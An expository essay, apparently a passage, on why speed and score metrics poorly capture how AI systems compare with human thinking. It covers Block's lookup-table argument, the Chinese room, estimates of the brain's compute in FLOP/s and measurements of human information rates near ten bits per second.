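# What speed and score metrics leave out when AI systems are compared with humans

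## Quantity and quality in the study of thinking

Researchers, companies and journalists often compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems with people using a single number, such as the arithmetic steps a machine carries out each second or the share of exam questions it gets right. Such numbers do not measure how the machine or the person reaches an answer. For example, a pocket calculator and a nine-year-old both give 56 as the answer to 7 × 8. The calculator is faster and makes no mistakes, and one could express both advantages exactly, as answers per second and percent correct. But the child has probably learnt the times table by heart and recalls the answer, whereas the calculator works it out with a general procedure that applies equally well to 6,143 × 872.

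Common metrics measure speed, volume or accuracy. Speed metrics include floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which count a computer's arithmetic steps, and bits per second, which count information. Volume metrics count output over a longer period, such as tokens per day. A token is the unit of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads and writes. Speed and volume metrics are both throughput metrics, because they measure how much a system processes or produces per unit of time. People usually compare accuracy with a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task. When a system's score reaches the baseline, people tend to make a parity claim, which is the claim that the system has reached human level.

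Critics answer that the numbers leave out a qualitative difference, a phrase that covers several easily confused complaints. Some critics mean a difference in process, the steps a system goes through and how they fit together, such as the difference between recalling 56 and calculating it. Others mean a difference in representations, the internal states that stand for something and that the system uses to produce its behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that draws inferences from English sentences. It could store the sentences in English and apply complicated rules to them, or it could first translate them into an artificial language that displays their logical form and then apply simpler rules. Still other critics mean a difference in subjective experience, or whether being the system feels like anything.

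Evidence for one of these complaints is not evidence for another. A researcher who finds that a network stores numbers in an unfamiliar format has learnt something about representation, but nothing about whether the network feels anything. Someone convinced that no machine is conscious may still have to admit that a particular machine adds by the method taught in school. A difference is also not always a shortfall. Block imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose minds are based on quite different engineering choices from ours. He says that calling them unintelligent for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism".

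In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr described information-processing systems at three levels: computational (what the system computes), algorithmic (by what procedure) and implementational (what physical mechanism carries it out). For 7 × 8, the computational level is multiplication, the algorithmic level is recall or some routine of shifting and adding, and the implementational level is neurons or circuits. Konigsberg (2026) points out in *Beyond Behavior* that a test of outputs operates only at the computational level, and that two systems that match there can differ profoundly in their algorithms. Accuracy scores therefore belong to the computational level, while FLOP/s describes the hardware. None of the usual metrics directly measures process and representation, which belong to the algorithmic level. A pattern of timings can hint at the process, though a single rate cannot. For example,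 a child who takes longer over 7 × 8 than over 7 × 3 may be adding up sevens. Experience has no obvious place in Marr's scheme.

A score also measures performance, but people usually want to know about competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or know the material and still fail because of nerves.

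A language model can do badly on a test of an ability it has. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which Hu and Frank (2024) tested language models on grammar in two ways. They asked the models which was the better English sentence, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", and they compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two sentences. The models often did better when judged by these probabilities. Answering a question about grammar is a separate task, and a model can fail at it while still tracking the grammar. Researchers guard far more often against high scores from models that lack an ability than against low scores from models that have it, which Millière and Rathkopf suspect is a human-centred bias.

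### Block's lookup table

Block takes up the limiting case, a machine whose performance is faultless. His target is an idea that grew out of Alan Turing's test of 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Human judges are a poor instrument, in Block's view, because they may reject an intelligent machine for its odd style or accept a mindless one that fools them. So he gives his opponent a better definition, with no judge in it: intelligence is the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of replies to a sequence of remarks, whatever the remarks may be. The word "capacity" lets in a paralysed person and someone who is playing dumb. He even grants, for the sake of argument, that one could define "sensible" without smuggling intelligence back in. Then he builds a machine that meets the definition:

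1. Take every string of sentences that a typist could type in an hour. English has finitely many words, so the number of strings is enormous but finite.
2. Keep only the strings that read as a conversation in which the author of every second sentence always replies sensibly. A huge team of programmers could in principle compile the list. To keep the replies coherent, they might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
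3. Store the list in a machine. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and carries on in this way until the hour is up.

Block's hypothetical machine has a sensible reply to anything the interrogator can type, but it only matches strings. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, the capacity to converse is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a doctrine Block calls psychologism. Under this doctrine, Martians whose processing differs from ours could still be intelligent, because it excludes certain kinds of processing without requiring all intelligent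 beings to share one kind.

Block argues that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would be intelligent in its own right, whoever made it, just as children are. This is his reply to the objection that every program merely passes on the intelligence of its programmers. When his lookup machine makes a clever pun, by contrast, a programmer has already thought of that pun for that exact conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He traces the machine's stupidity to its elementary processing, though, and would call it just as stupid if its table had come about by a cosmic accident, with no programmers.

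This is also where the argument is weakest. Millière and Rathkopf deny that a table of memorised sums is competent at addition, because it cannot handle new sums. Block cannot use that reason, because his table never receives a remark it doesn't already contain. He argues instead that the machine lacks a "richness" of processing, but admits that he cannot say much about what that richness is. He offers no theory that would compel readers who don't share his verdict about the toaster to accept it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that the machine's failing is in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If that is right, a better description of behaviour would be enough to rule out the machine as intelligent, without Block's appeal to processing.

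The more common objection is that no such table could exist, and Block does the calculation himself. The psychologist George Miller and colleagues estimated that there are around 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, a figure he calls arbitrary, and that an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences. The table would then need (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, strings, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block suggests using a smaller, branching tree that holds one reply to each possible remark. Only the interrogator's 50 sentences then multiply, but the tree still has 10⁷⁵⁰ branches by the same arithmetic, so this does not help much.

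Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a Turing test a memorising machine could pass, given the physical limits on how much information space-time can hold and how quickly signals can cross it. *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) gives his answer as a few seconds at most.

Block's defence is that his machine need only be logically possible. Behaviourists generally offered their definitions as accounts of a concept, and such an account has to hold in every conceivable case, so one conceivable exception refutes it even if the exception is physically impossible. That defence seems correct. But most people who cite a conversation or a test score are offering evidence rather than defining a word, and physical limits matter a great deal to evidence. If no table can keep up a conversation for a minute, then a machine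 that keeps one up for an hour is not a table, and anyone who has watched it do so has learnt something about its internal workings.

McDermott (2014), in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test*, adds ground rules for the argument. The table must be exhaustive, with no reliance on a vaguely imagined set of tricks, and it may not come from sentient beings who act out replies to every possible input. The ban on tricks rules out a hybrid that Block also suggests, a smaller table plus some clever shortcuts, which would do only as well as a bored and distracted human. Nobody can be sure that such a hybrid is stupid until someone specifies the shortcuts. The ban on sentient authors rules out the Aunt Bertha team but allows a table that arose by cosmic accident.

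The objection from size, however, applies only to open-ended tests. An exam with 200 fixed questions needs a table with only 200 entries, which anyone who has seen the questions can write out on a few sheets of paper. A lookup machine could therefore pass such an exam, even though it is impossible to build one that can hold a conversation. Many of the scores quoted for AI systems come from fixed sets of questions. Konigsberg goes too far in claiming that no behavioural test can tell a system that reasons from one that has memorised a table. That is true of Block's complete table, but a real table has no answers once the examiner changes the questions. Researchers can also look inside a network for signs of how it gets its answers.

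### The Chinese room and the matter of speed

Daniel Dennett, who responded to an early version of Block's paper at a conference in 1978, proposed amending the behaviourist definition so that intelligence would be the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion of search, in which each added step multiplies the work. Block answered that this concedes his point, because it puts a condition on internal processing. He also doubted that brains avoid such explosions; perhaps they only postpone them for long enough. Dennett's amendment makes the quantity of resources a method uses part of what separates intelligence from imitation.

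Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, made a related case for speed against John Searle's Chinese room. Searle devised this thought experiment in 1980 to refute "strong AI", the view that running the right program is enough to give a computer a mind, and he retold it in *Scientific American* (1990). A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a set of rules for handling them. He follows the rules and returns replies that pass for a Chinese speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concludes that a program cannot by itself supply meaning, because it consists of rules about the shapes of symbols. He rejects programs in general as a source of mind, which is a much broader claim than Block's rejection of one crude kind of processing.

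The man who follows a rule book in Searle's Chinese room would take an absurdly long time over each reply. Searle considers this irrelevant because a slow thinker is still a thinker. Dennett argues that speed is "of the essence" because a creature that cannot work out what is happening around it in time to act is not practically intelligent, however complex its brain. He imagines two machines that run the same program, one of them about a million times slower because it is made of beer cans and string. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through the world. In his view, one may therefore call the fast machine literally a mind and withhold the word from the slow one.

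The speed that matters in this argument is relative to the surroundings. If events in the world unfolded a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. Dennett also denies that sheer speed beyond some critical level produces a mind. His requirement is closer to a deadline, and in his argument a machine that already meets it gains nothing by running faster. Both of his machines also have the right program from the start. His argument therefore gives little support for ranking a computer above a brain on raw operations per second, although it does give a good reason not to dismiss speed as a mere detail of hardware.

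In the same issue as Searle's article, Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, replied with a parody. Someone in the 1860s wants to refute James Clerk Maxwell's proposal that light consists of electromagnetic waves, so he pumps a magnet up and down in a dark room. By Maxwell's theory this produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays black, and he concludes that electricity and magnetism cannot amount to light. In fact the magnet oscillates too slowly by a factor of 10¹⁵, and the waves are too long and too weak for the human eye to detect. The room contains radiation of the same kind as light, but nobody in it could tell, and Searle's room might mislead its visitors in the same way. The Churchlands agree with Searle that his room does not understand Chinese, but they argue that he cannot establish a general law about symbols from how the room strikes us.

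The parody also shows that a large enough change in a quantity, in this case frequency, can turn a dark room into a lit one. Maxwell had a theory that explained why frequency has this effect, but no accepted theory similarly connects operations per second to understanding. Without one, comparing speeds can lead to the wrong conclusion. Churchland and Churchland noted that signals travelled roughly a million times faster in the computers of 1990 than in the brain, yet those computers took far longer than a real visual system to recognise objects. They attributed this to architecture, since the eye sends almost a million signals to the brain at once, while a conventional computer worked through its steps in sequence.

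The two replies to Searle disagree about slow minds. Searle had also imagined a gymnasium full of people acting out a network of neurons. Churchland and Churchland calculated that a fair version would need at least 10¹⁴ people, the populations of more than 10,000 earths, because the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with over 10³ connections each. They held that if somebody did assemble these people, we should assume by default that this large, slow brain would think. Dennett, by contrast, would not call his machine of beer cans a mind.

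Dennett suspects that his quarrel with Searle was about experience all along. Searle allows that a silicon device might reproduce a brain's behaviour in real time and still be a "total zombie", with no experience. Dennett objects that no evidence available to other people could then settle whether anyone has a mind. Whichever of them is right, a critic who holds Searle's view cannot use test results to support it, because if even perfect behaviour would not settle whether a system has experience, a poor score would not either.

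### From a score to a claim about thinking

Inferring reasoning or understanding from a test score relies on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the general ability that its users say it measures. Konigsberg complains that reports on AI routinely fail to check this. When a language model passes the US Medical Licensing Examination or the bar exam, the reports present the pass as a sign of medical reasoning or legal knowledge, although nobody has investigated how the model produced its answers.

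It is fair to treat the same exam pass as better evidence of ability in a human than in an AI system, because examiners already know that a person who can answer these questions can usually answer others like them. Millière and Rathkopf observe that the methods of experimental psychology rely on many such assumptions, and that there is no prior reason to expect them to hold for language models. Konigsberg similarly points out that we believe a person who reports pain partly because she has a nervous system like ours and learnt the word by being hurt.

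A score or speed can show that a machine thinks like a person only if other conditions hold. For an exam score to show a general ability, the questions must be new to the machine, and whatever produced the right answers must also work on other questions of the same kind. Showing that the machine reaches its answers as people do also requires evidence about the steps it takes. For a count of operations per second to show likeness to human thinking, there must be some reason to believe that the machine's operations and events in the brain do comparable work.

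## Estimating the brain in operations per second

Estimating how fast a computer must be to match a brain requires converting the activity of nerve cells into computer operations. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million fibres run from the retina to the brain, and each signals edges or movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100, or 10⁹, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

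In an earlier calculation, which he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec started from the same 10⁹ but scaled it up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He predicted from the falling price of computing that a $10,000 computer would reach that speed by about 2020 or 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he again expected cheap machines to have the necessary power in the 2020s.

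*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) reviews estimates by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist. In 1999 Kurzweil counted connections between neurons instead, and multiplied 10¹⁴ connections by 200 calculations a second each to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In a 2005 book he allowed about 1,000 calculations for every signal that crosses a connection, to cover complicated effects in the receiving cell. This gave 10¹⁹ calculations a second as an upper bound for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce someone's personality. In the same book he took a simulation of 10⁴ neurons in the cerebellum, which needed 10⁸ calculations a second, and scaled it up to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. The two 2005 figures differ by a factor of 10,000, mostly because he assumed different amounts of biological detail.

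### Counting spikes

Joseph Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that wanted to forecast when AI systems would be able to do what people do. He trained in philosophy and consulted more than 30 experts for the report, which considers four methods. In the one he trusts most, he estimates how much arithmetic a computer would need to model the brain's cells closely enough to reproduce what the brain can do. Processes inside a cell affect the rest of the brain only by changing the signals the cell sends, so the model can leave out any that don't change those signals.

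Neurons signal mainly by electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a neuron's output fibre to junctions called synapses, where it raises or lowers the voltage of other neurons and so makes them more or less likely to fire. The main calculation goes as follows:

1. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, so it has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. A neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second.
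3. Modelling the effect of one arriving spike takes 1 to 100 floating-point operations. The total is therefore 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Neurons fire much less often on average than the 200 times a second Kurzweil assumed. Many other authors assumed around 10 or 100. Some neurons can fire more than 300 times a second, but they can't all keep that up, because spikes use energy. According to one study Carlsmith relies on, an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and 13 a second would use more than the whole body does. Recordings may also make the rate look too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells and miss nearly silent ones.

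One operation per spike is enough if all that matters is how far the spike shifts the receiving neuron's voltage, because a computer can then add a stored number for the strength of the synapse. The upper figure is 100 because one proposal holds that a synapse needs at least 40 operations to model how its response rises and fades, and 100 leaves some margin above that.

Carlsmith separately estimates the computation needed for each neuron's "decision" to fire. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 100 FLOP/s, and the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a detailed classic one, takes about a million. Multiplied by 10¹¹ neurons, this again gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks that learning probably fits within the same range, because gradient descent, the usual way of training artificial networks, only roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network whose connections stay fixed. The agreement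 between these estimates supports the range less than it appears to, because he started from one operation per spike, added a margin of up to a hundredfold, and noticed that various models fell inside it. He describes his low and high choices as "neither principled nor fully independent".

Several of these choices could change the estimate by a large factor. If a computer had to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrived, the estimate would start at 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. An artificial network built to imitate a detailed model of a single cortical neuron needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which would imply 10²¹ for the brain. The estimate could also be lower, because thousands of neighbouring neurons may vary together in only about ten independent ways, and a program might then need to track ten quantities rather than thousands of cells. Carlsmith finds the arguments for a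 lower estimate more persuasive.

He also tries the method on a machine whose speed he knows, the V100, an Nvidia graphics chip that many researchers used for AI. It has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors, a clock that ticks 10⁹ times a second, and a speed of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one operation per transistor per tick and get 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times too high because a single arithmetic operation takes many transistors. Nobody knows whether a synapse is more like a transistor or a whole arithmetic unit. An estimate based on counting synapses could therefore be far too high as well, or it could be too low if important computation happens inside them.

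### Scaling up from vision

Carlsmith's second method, like Moravec's, starts from a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do. He points out that besides finding edges and movement, the retina can anticipate where a moving object will be, adapt to changes in light, and signal that something expected has failed to appear. Artificial networks that predict the output of real retinal cells need roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, although Carlsmith is very unsure of these numbers.

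Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain adds more uncertainty, because the brain comes out 10³ to 10⁶ times as large depending on whether one scales by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Carlsmith's summary of his work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), gives results of 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations per second on Moravec's account of the retina and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ on the newer one. The estimates thus span eight powers of ten, even though the retina is one of the best-understood circuits in the nervous system. The retina also may not be typical of the brain, since it is more specialised and less able to change with experience.

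Carlsmith also makes an estimate from the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. An efficient image classifier uses about 10⁹ operations on one picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. To turn that into a figure for the brain, he has to guess how much of the visual cortex does anything like classifying pictures, and how much more arithmetic the classifier would need to be as good as a person. He calls his guesses "very made-up". They give a range from 10¹³ to about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which overlaps with the estimate from counting spikes, but different guesses could easily have given a different range.

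Physics gives a possible upper limit on the operations per second needed to imitate the brain. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, and ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so even an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ standard operations a second. Imitating the brain could still require more, because the brain might do work that erases few bits but takes a great many standard operations to reproduce. Several experts nevertheless told Carlsmith they were confident that the true requirement is far below this limit.

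Estimates from other authors differ even more. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, an AI Impacts web page that collects them, lists answers from 10¹² to 10²⁸. Much of the difference comes from the level of detail at which people count. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that modeling the brain's spiking neurons would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and that including its metabolism would raise that to 10²⁵. Researchers who measure people's behavior instead of their cells' activity arrive at only about ten bits per second.

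### Enough is not the same as equivalent

Carlsmith concludes that a computer with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could more likely than not match the human brain's performance on tasks if it ran the right software, which he warns could be very difficult to make. He sees less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s would be needed. These probabilities are his own judgements, and he notes that neuroscientists have reached no consensus and that the people who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. By tasks he means turning certain inputs into certain outputs, such as reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and writing a competent review within a week. His definition leaves out consciousness, so a machine could meet it without having any experience.

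He explains this kind of number with a comparison. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge across a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks, and the only bridge you know of is an old one. If it is brick, you can count its bricks and conclude that, say, 100,000 are enough. You still don't know the smallest number that would do, because the old bridge may contain far more than it needs. If the old bridge is steel, you could still try to work out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel. But it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to unless you say what you want the bricks for.

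Carlsmith declines to call 10¹⁵ FLOP/s the brain's equivalent because the phrase could mean several things. It might mean the least arithmetic that could do the brain's tasks by any method, but studying one brain cannot reveal that minimum. It might mean the arithmetic needed to do those tasks in a brain-like way, which requires deciding how brain-like the machine must be. Or it might mean the arithmetic needed by a system that people could realistically train or build, which raises questions about training methods that can't be settled from the brain's anatomy. People who use phrases like "a computer as powerful as a human brain" usually don't specify which meaning they intend.

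### What the count leaves out

The most common objection is that the estimate describes the brain's hardware, not its software. The main calculation does not depend on which neurons connect to which. Randomly rewiring a brain while keeping the same number of connections and the same firing rate would leave the estimate at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, although that brain presumably could not perform even simple tasks. The count also ignores the strengths that synapses acquire through learning and leaves out Marr's algorithmic level entirely.

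Even a map of a brain's wiring would not be enough to simulate it. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. As of 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations. A modern computer has far more than enough speed to run simple models of 302 neurons, but researchers lack knowledge of what those neurons do.

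Moravec and Kurzweil both knew that software was a separate problem, and argued that it would be solved in time. Machine learning changes the problem somewhat, because training turns computing power and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand. But training takes much more computation than running the result. Carlsmith's example is the image classifier ResNet-152, which takes about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train. A computer fast enough to run a program with human abilities might therefore be far too slow to train one.

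The count also leaves out memory. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large simulation of the brain, would have needed about 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its synapses. He didn't have that much storage, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith assumes that a machine has all the memory and internal communication it needs, so he warns that his estimates don't show which actual computers could match a person.

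Another objection is that the brain doesn't work in floating-point steps at all. A reader commenting on the AI Impacts page points out that simulating a few large molecules and their surroundings takes a powerful computer, whereas a modest chip can perfectly imitate a Z80, a simple early processor. It would be odd to conclude that the molecules compute more than the Z80. The reader is right that the computing power needed to simulate something does not measure how much computing it does. But this does not refute Carlsmith, who assumes only that some program made of floating-point operations could do the same tasks as the brain, not that neurons perform such operations.

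Comparing a processor's clock with the firing of neurons is even more misleading. The V100's clock ticks about a billion times for every spike of a neuron that fires once a second, yet the chip's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is only a tenth of Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. This is because the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses working at the same time, whereas the chip completes about 100,000 operations per tick. Clock speed is informative when the circuit stays the same, since a chip run at a thousandth of the speed takes a thousand times as long. Arguably, it could also show how much faster the brain's own procedure would run in silicon, but only once somebody knew the procedure and had a circuit for it.

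### Whether the material matters

Some philosophers doubt that any digital computer, however well programmed, could feasibly do what the brain does. The usual view is that computation is medium independent, so the same formal procedure can run in silicon, brass or anything else with enough distinct states. *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (Chirimuuta, 2026) replaces this with a practical test. A system passes if some formal description accounts for everything it is known to do and people could feasibly run that description in a fundamentally different material. A description that tracked every molecule in the brain might meet the first condition, but running it would take far too many resources. People can run today's artificial neural networks, but these reproduce only a few of the brain's abilities.

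Her argument that the brain fails the test is about energy. A person can send signals with an arm. If only "up" and "down" count, each position carries one bit. If the angle counts too, each position can carry much more, but the code then depends on what arms can do and is harder to transfer to, say, a candle. The way to signal that uses the least energy is to exploit as many of a material's own properties as possible. Brains evolved under tight limits on energy, so they probably exploit the chemistry of living cells. A description of the brain would miss much of what it does if it left out this chemistry, but would take too many resources to run on a digital machine if it included it. She concludes that human-like artificial general intelligence, by which she means a system that achieves the full set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, by approximating the brain's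 own procedures, is not feasible on digital hardware. She allows that neural networks may have an "alien" kind of intelligence.

Gualtiero Piccinini defends medium independence partly by pointing to artificial networks that model the visual system well. Zoe Drayson argues that the physical details of neurons affect how the brain computes without tying the computation itself to neurons. Chirimuuta answers that independence in principle means little if the alternative to neurons would need a data centre the size of Asia.

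Chirimuuta and Carlsmith disagree mainly about chemical signalling. Carlsmith guesses that neuropeptides, gases such as nitric oxide and non-neuronal cells add little to the brain's total operations per second, because most of their signals are slow or spread over many cells at once. He also relies on his impression that neuroscientists treat them as secondary. Chirimuuta thinks neuroscience favours electrical signals because they are easier to record, and Carlsmith concedes that the consensus may partly reflect limits on what can be recorded.

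Her argument is weakest where it moves from high energy use to infeasibility. It gives good reason to expect that a digital imitation would use more energy than a brain, but it doesn't show how much more, and a computer can draw on a power station. She acknowledges that nobody has worked out how much energy it would take to simulate the chemical and electrical activity of even one neural circuit. Evolution's limits can also support the opposite conclusion. As Carlsmith observes, a brain has to grow from a small genome and use slow, unreliable parts, so some of its complexity may only make up for handicaps that computers don't share.

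### Hardware that has reached the budget

Computers had already reached most of these figures when Carlsmith wrote in 2020. A V100 GPU then cost around $10,000 and performed up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so ten of them would have supplied his central estimate of 10¹⁵ for about $100,000. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, performed about 4 × 10¹⁷, more than the top of the range he got by counting spikes. Moravec's hardware forecast was therefore good, if a floating-point operation counts as roughly one of his instructions.

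If the estimate is right, a shortage of operations per second no longer explains why machines running on the largest computers fail at things people can do. Anyone who still thinks hardware is the obstacle has to argue that the estimate is too low, as Chirimuuta in effect does, or point to memory, energy or the cost of training.

A computer that exceeds Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s can't necessarily think like a person, or even do what a person does. Fugaku exceeds it and is not a general intelligence. This doesn't refute Carlsmith, because he said only that the speed would be enough with the right software, which nobody had. The same condition makes his estimate very hard to test. When a fast machine fails, either the software is inadequate or the estimate is too low, and we can't tell which from the failure alone. A program that did everything a brain can do on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would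 confirm his estimate, but few people would still need the estimate by then.

Better evidence that computing power matters is that AI improved as computers got faster. Moravec argued in 1998 that AI systems tend to improve as quickly as researchers' machines do. Robotics researchers worked with about a million instructions a second until around 1990 and about 100 million by the mid-1990s, when robots began to succeed at tasks such as driving long distances at speed. Carlsmith likewise counts the supply of FLOP/s among the main causes of recent progress in AI. This history is a good reason to expect more computing power to bring more ability, but it would be just as good a reason if the brain's figure were 10¹² or 10²¹, so it doesn't support the idea that something special happens at 10¹⁵.

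## Measuring human thought at ten bits per second

Carlsmith's FLOP/s estimate starts from the brain's cells. Researchers can instead measure how fast a person gets through a task, in bits of information per second. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), did this for a dozen activities, from typing to Tetris, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). They concluded that people take in and act on only about 10 bits per second. They also estimate that the light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit more than a billion bits per second, and they find the gap between the two figures very hard to explain.

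### What a bit is

A bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities, such as the result of a fair coin toss. Each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities, so 20 bits settle a choice among 2²⁰, or about a million. In the game Twenty Questions, one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with up to 20 yes-or-no questions, each of which ideally halves the remaining possibilities. Zheng and Meister reason that if the guesser usually wins, the thinker must have chosen from about a million things. The thinker makes this 20-bit choice in a few seconds, which is a rate of 10 bits per second or less.

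Possibilities are rarely all equally likely. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, therefore defined the information in a message of probability p as −log₂ p bits. A letter with a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits, whereas the "u" after a "q" in English carries almost none, because everyone expects it. The average over all the possible messages, each weighted by its probability, is the entropy:

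H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is before a message arrives, so it depends on what that person already knows. Someone who knows a poem by heart gets no information from hearing its next line.

### The typist and the Rubik's cube

Zheng and Meister's main example is an advanced typist who copies a handwritten manuscript at 120 words a minute:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

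Shannon estimated in 1951 that English has only about 1 bit of entropy per character because it is so predictable. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry about 4.75 bits, and the typist's rate would be nearly 50 bits per second. Typists rely on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when they type random letters. In The Transmitter's interview *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister expresses ten bits per second as about 1,000 different strings that the typist could produce in the next second. This typist is unusually fast; The New York Times (2024) reported that the 168,000 volunteers in the typing study averaged 51 words a minute, which is about 4 bits per second by the same calculation.

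Finger speed may limit the typist's rate. To separate perception from movement, Zheng and Meister considered competitors who inspect a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. In 2023 Tommy Cherry set a world record of 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds of inspection. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or about 11.8 bits per second. (The preprint misprints the number of arrangements as 4.3 × 10¹⁶ instead of 4.3 × 10¹⁹.) Competitors tend to divide their time about equally between inspecting the cube and turning it. Zheng and Meister argue that the split would be very different if hand speed were the bottleneck.

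Cherry also had to memorise the cube, so memory rather than perception may have limited his rate. Zheng and Meister respond by citing a contest in which people memorise a shuffled pack of cards and recall its order five minutes after first seeing it. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and the champion memorised one in 12.74 seconds, which gives 17.7 bits per second. Having to remember for longer evidently doesn't lower the rate. But both contests require people to store everything they see, so neither can measure how fast perception would be without storage.

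### Which differences count

Zheng and Meister's table covers these rates:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10–12 |
| Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded (inspection) | 11.8 |
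| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The highest rate is ten times the lowest. Zheng and Meister think this hardly matters, which is reasonable because they want to explain a hundred-million-fold gap, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants a human baseline for machines. Angle's article *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, on the website of the brain-implant company Paradromics, describes the same evidence as a bottleneck of less than 50 bits per second.

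Some of the spread comes from how researchers count information. The table gives 13 bits per second for listening to speech and 39 for producing it, although a listener has to keep up with the speaker. The listening figure comes from applying the typist's method to a narrator who reads 160 words a minute. The speaking figure comes from a study of syllables, and Zheng and Meister acknowledge that it still includes much of the redundancy of language. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites similar estimates of about 39 bits per second when researchers analyse speech as sounds and about 13 when they analyse it as words.

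The figure for reading assumes that the eye takes in seven to nine letters every 200 to 250 milliseconds. Xie and Alanwar (2026) report in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that an ordinary reading speed for non-fiction is 238 words a minute. By the typist's method, that is only about 20 bits per second. The figure for recognising objects comes from a 1956 experiment in which 50 people saw 16 line drawings for half a second, and most could name two. If each name is a choice among 1,000 common nouns, it carries about 10 bits, so two names in half a second make 40 bits per second. Assuming a vocabulary of 30,000 nouns would have raised this to about 60. Recognising objects also demands the least memory of the tasks, which suggests that storage does slow people down in the memory contests.

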